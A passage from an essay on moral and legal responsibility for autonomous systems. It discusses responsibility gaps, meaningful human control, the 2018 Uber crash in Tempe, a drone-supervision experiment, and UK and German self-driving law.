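Another of Matthias's examples involves a tradeoff chosen in advance. A program screens patients for lung cancer in places that have no specialist. Its programmer accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best anyone could, and so can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm if people knew the program's limits beforehand.

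Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer. On a cautious setting, a screening program finds all 10 and wrongly alarms 250 healthy people. On a less cautious setting, it finds 8 and alarms 50. Choosing the cautious setting therefore means frightening 200 more people to find two more cancers. That choice may well be right, and it would be unfair to blame the programmer for one patient's false alarm. But somebody still owes the patients an explanation of why 100 more false alarms were acceptable for each extra cancer found.

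Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into several. In a *culpability gap*, there is nobody people can fairly blame. In an *accountability gap*, nobody can explain the system's behaviour to the people it harmed or to the public. In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build and use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm. A tradeoff that a programmer chose in advance might leave a culpability gap but no accountability gap.

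In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) argues that people who delegate a task to a system are responsible for what it does, even when they could not foresee the harm. This would close more of the responsibility gap. In one example, a self-driving car detects a child late because of striped shadows on the road. It asks its user to take over, but she doesn't have enough time, and the car hits the child. Porter holds both the user and the people who designed and approved the system responsible, but would blame them only if they were negligent, left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or had no purpose good enough to justify the risk.

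This is persuasive about the people who approved the car but harder to accept about Jacinta, who had no say in its rules and no realistic chance to stop it. Some philosophers conclude that such cases involve too many responsible people, which brings back the difficulty of dividing responsibility among them.

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that apply naturally to choices made in advance. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that make those reasons relevant. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for it. Liu and Xu explain that the proposal builds on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza,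 who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires anyone to be present when the system acts. A committee's rule can meet both, but it fails the tracking condition if the car can't detect the facts the committee cared about. It fails the tracing condition if one person understands the software and someone who doesn't understand it accepts responsibility for it.

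The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest human. Supervisors of fast systems are obvious candidates, as Green's criticism of nominal oversight suggests. Choosing tradeoffs in advance could produce another kind, such as a junior ethics officer who signs for weights that managers have already fixed. One way to tell whether the officer is in this position is to ask what would have happened if they had refused to sign.

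### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
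|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its classification and discarded its record of her movement each time |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause in braking |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
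| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. This was a failure of tracking, since the car did not respond to a person in the road, which is about as strong a reason to slow down as there could be.

Uber called the pause *action suppression*. It applied when avoiding a collision required the car to brake harder, or more abruptly, than its normal limits allowed. The software then held back its planned braking for a second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. Needless braking endangers the people behind. Other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test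 cars in 25 of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents, though not necessarily because the cars had braked needlessly.

The car was designed to brake hard after the pause only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Otherwise, it would slow gradually and sound an alarm.

The pause was a tradeoff chosen in advance, and it is possible to write down what it depended on. Let f be the share of alarms that are false, B the harm done by a needless emergency stop, and D the extra harm from waiting a second when the hazard is real. Pausing does less harm than braking at once if

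fB > (1 − f)D

If D is 50 times B, pausing is better only when more than 98 percent of alarms are false. If the operator deals with nine out of ten real hazards in time, the average extra harm falls to 5 times B, and pausing is better when more than about 83 percent of alarms are false. These numbers are invented, but the threshold depends on how often the operator acts in time, so anyone who set the pause was also relying on the operator's attention.

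A few months earlier, in the autumn of 2017, Uber had removed the second person from its test cars, which allowed it to run more of them but made it less likely that someone would step in quickly enough. The car also gave no alert when the pause began, only when it ended, which left the operator 0.2 seconds to take over, far less than drivers need.

Choosing another setting, the limit on how abruptly braking could build up, meant deciding how hard the car might hit someone as well as how comfortable its passengers would be. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 30 to 35 miles per hour under the limit it had then, and at about 20 to 25 under the looser limit that Uber adopted afterwards.

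The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

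Uber removed the pause after the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company found no increase in false alarms at test speeds of up to 25 miles per hour. This suggests that Uber had other ways to deal with false alarms, though it doesn't prove that the pause was useless at 45 miles per hour.

The operator was also badly at fault. Phone records indicated that a television show was streaming throughout the trip, and the operator was looking down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's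 insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a prosecutor said there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

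Uber's Advanced Technologies Group chose the tradeoff, but the NTSB's account of the software's pause names no engineer or manager. That is normal, because the agency investigates causes and doesn't assign blame. This also isn't the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes, since the software paused as its designers intended.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and the company kept its self-driving cars off public roads for nine months. But the NTSB, which asked about the software's built-in pause before braking, had no power to punish anyone for it, and the criminal case concerned an operator who had not been watching the road. As far as the public record shows, nobody who chose the pause had to defend it in person before a body that could penalise them.

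The operator only partly fits Elish's description, because someone with a clear view of the road and more than five seconds to react had real control and a duty to use it. But the operator's conviction did not establish whether the pause was a reasonable choice.

### An experiment on feeling responsible

A system can leave its supervisor with less choice than the Tempe operator had. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the supervisor's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, the drone got into difficulty and an alarm sounded. When the video ended, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

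An AI system blocked some of the actions as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. A correct action was available in each of the first nine videos, but in the last one every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those in every other group. The overall difference was large (H = 98.87 on a test that compares ranked answers) and would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly from one another. Participants with one action also chose faster and more accurately. They could have refused the action, but participants in all the groups rejected every available action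 in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

No participant could have prevented the last crash, but those with several actions felt more responsible for it than those with one. A company could exploit this by adding options that make no difference, and Faas and colleagues warn against such *pseudo-choices*. Participants with one action felt less responsible themselves, but they didn't hold the system's developer more responsible. If real supervisors react the same way, nobody may think to ask about the people who decided beforehand which actions to allow.

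The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible a court or the public would consider them. The participants were amateurs supervising an imaginary drone, and the published analysis didn't cover the responsibility of the company that would operate it.

### British and German law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely settles who is responsible before a crash happens. Every vehicle authorised to drive itself must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the government for how it drives. A person who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself is the *user-in-charge*, and generally can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. If the car asks them to take over, this protection lasts until the time allowed runs out. If a vehicle needs no such person, a licensed operator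 oversees its journeys.

The government can fine these companies and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Compensation falls under a separate 2018 act. The insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

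The 2024 act would protect Jacinta better than Porter's theory does, at least if her car was authorised. It would not have excused the Tempe operator, who was supervising an unfinished test system. The act also fits Bovens's definition fairly well, because it identifies a company in advance and gives officials power to question and punish it. But officials might ask only whether the company's cars are safe enough overall, in which case the company would never have to explain how its cars trade off a cyclist's risk against a passenger's.

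Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's *keeper*, usually its owner, must generally pay for injuries regardless of fault. The keeper must also have insurance. Since 2017 the act has let drivers turn their attention away from the road in some automated cars, as long as they take over when the car signals them to or when the need is obvious. The car must record whether the person or the system was driving.

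For vehicles without a driver, rules from 2021 require a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. For example, if the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it enters a safe state before requesting approval. The technical supervisor doesn't have to watch the whole journey, so the law doesn't depend on anyone intervening within a second. Manufacturers must assess the vehicle's risks, among other duties, and may be liable for defects.

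Both countries make it fairly easy for an injured cyclist to get compensation. But the insurer may pay without anyone justifying the rule the car followed. Countries that want an explanation as well as compensation have to provide for it separately.

### Four arrangements compared

The table compares four arrangements on five tests of whether someone can properly answer for a tradeoff. Each column shows how an arrangement does when people run it competently.

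| Test | Live consultation | Fixed weights | Escalation | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a named chooser? | Yes, whoever gave the answer | Only if somebody signs for them | Yes, if an answer comes; otherwise whoever chose the fallback | The supervisor has a name but didn't choose the action |
| Did the chooser foresee the case? | Yes, they saw it | They knew the kind of case at best | Yes, if they had time to understand it | Often only once it had begun |
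| Were there real alternatives? | Yes, if more than one option was workable | Yes, before release | Only those that had not yet expired | Only while a veto could still work |
| Who has a duty to explain? | The person who answered | Nobody, unless a law or regulator requires it | The person who answered and whoever set the threshold | Often the supervisor alone |
| Who can revise the choice? | The same person, for the next case | The developer, for the whole fleet | Whoever controls the threshold and the stored answers | The supervisor can stop the system but seldom change its rule |

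When a system's weights are fixed in advance, the hardest parts of accountability are identifying who chose them and requiring an explanation. A written record could solve the first problem by naming the person who chose each setting, including settings that look technical. It would also list the alternatives they rejected, with the expected effects on cyclists and passengers, state what the choice depended on, and stay with that version of the software after the people had left. A rule required Knight Capital's chief executive to certify the firm's trading controls, but the controls still failed, so a signature is not enough unless someone checks what it certifies.

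To deal with cases nobody foresaw, the committee can keep a list of the simulated scenes it studied. After an injury, investigators would check the list for a similar scene. If they found one, the committee would have to justify its choice. If they didn't, it would have to explain how it missed the case, add the crash to the list and decide again.

Supervision most often fails because the supervisor has no real alternative. A log can show when the hazard became visible, when the system raised an alarm and when the last chance to intervene passed. The Tempe operator had more than five seconds to see Herzberg but only 0.2 seconds after the alarm, so the log can support either the claim that the operator had a real alternative or the claim that they didn't. Systems that escalate questions to a person should also log the ones that nobody answered in time, because whoever chose the fallback action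 is responsible for the outcome in those cases.

Nobody has to explain these records unless an outside body can demand them and penalise the people responsible. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require companies to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary, and that the regulators evaluate them. It also asked Arizona to have experts examine a company's plans, including those for dealing with inattentive operators, before granting a permit. Such experts could have made Uber justify the braking pause before it tested the car on public roads. They would have had more reason to insist on a justification if the panel had included someone who walks or cycles on those roads.

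The power to revise a rule is useful only if something prompts people to use it. A change in any assumption on the record should trigger a new review. If Uber had recorded that the pause relied on an attentive operator, someone would have had to reconsider the pause or sign to keep it when Uber removed the second person. A review after a crash also has to reach the people who control the rule. At the time of the crash, every other Volvo of that model in Uber's test fleet ran the same software, so replacing the operator would have left the pause in all of them.
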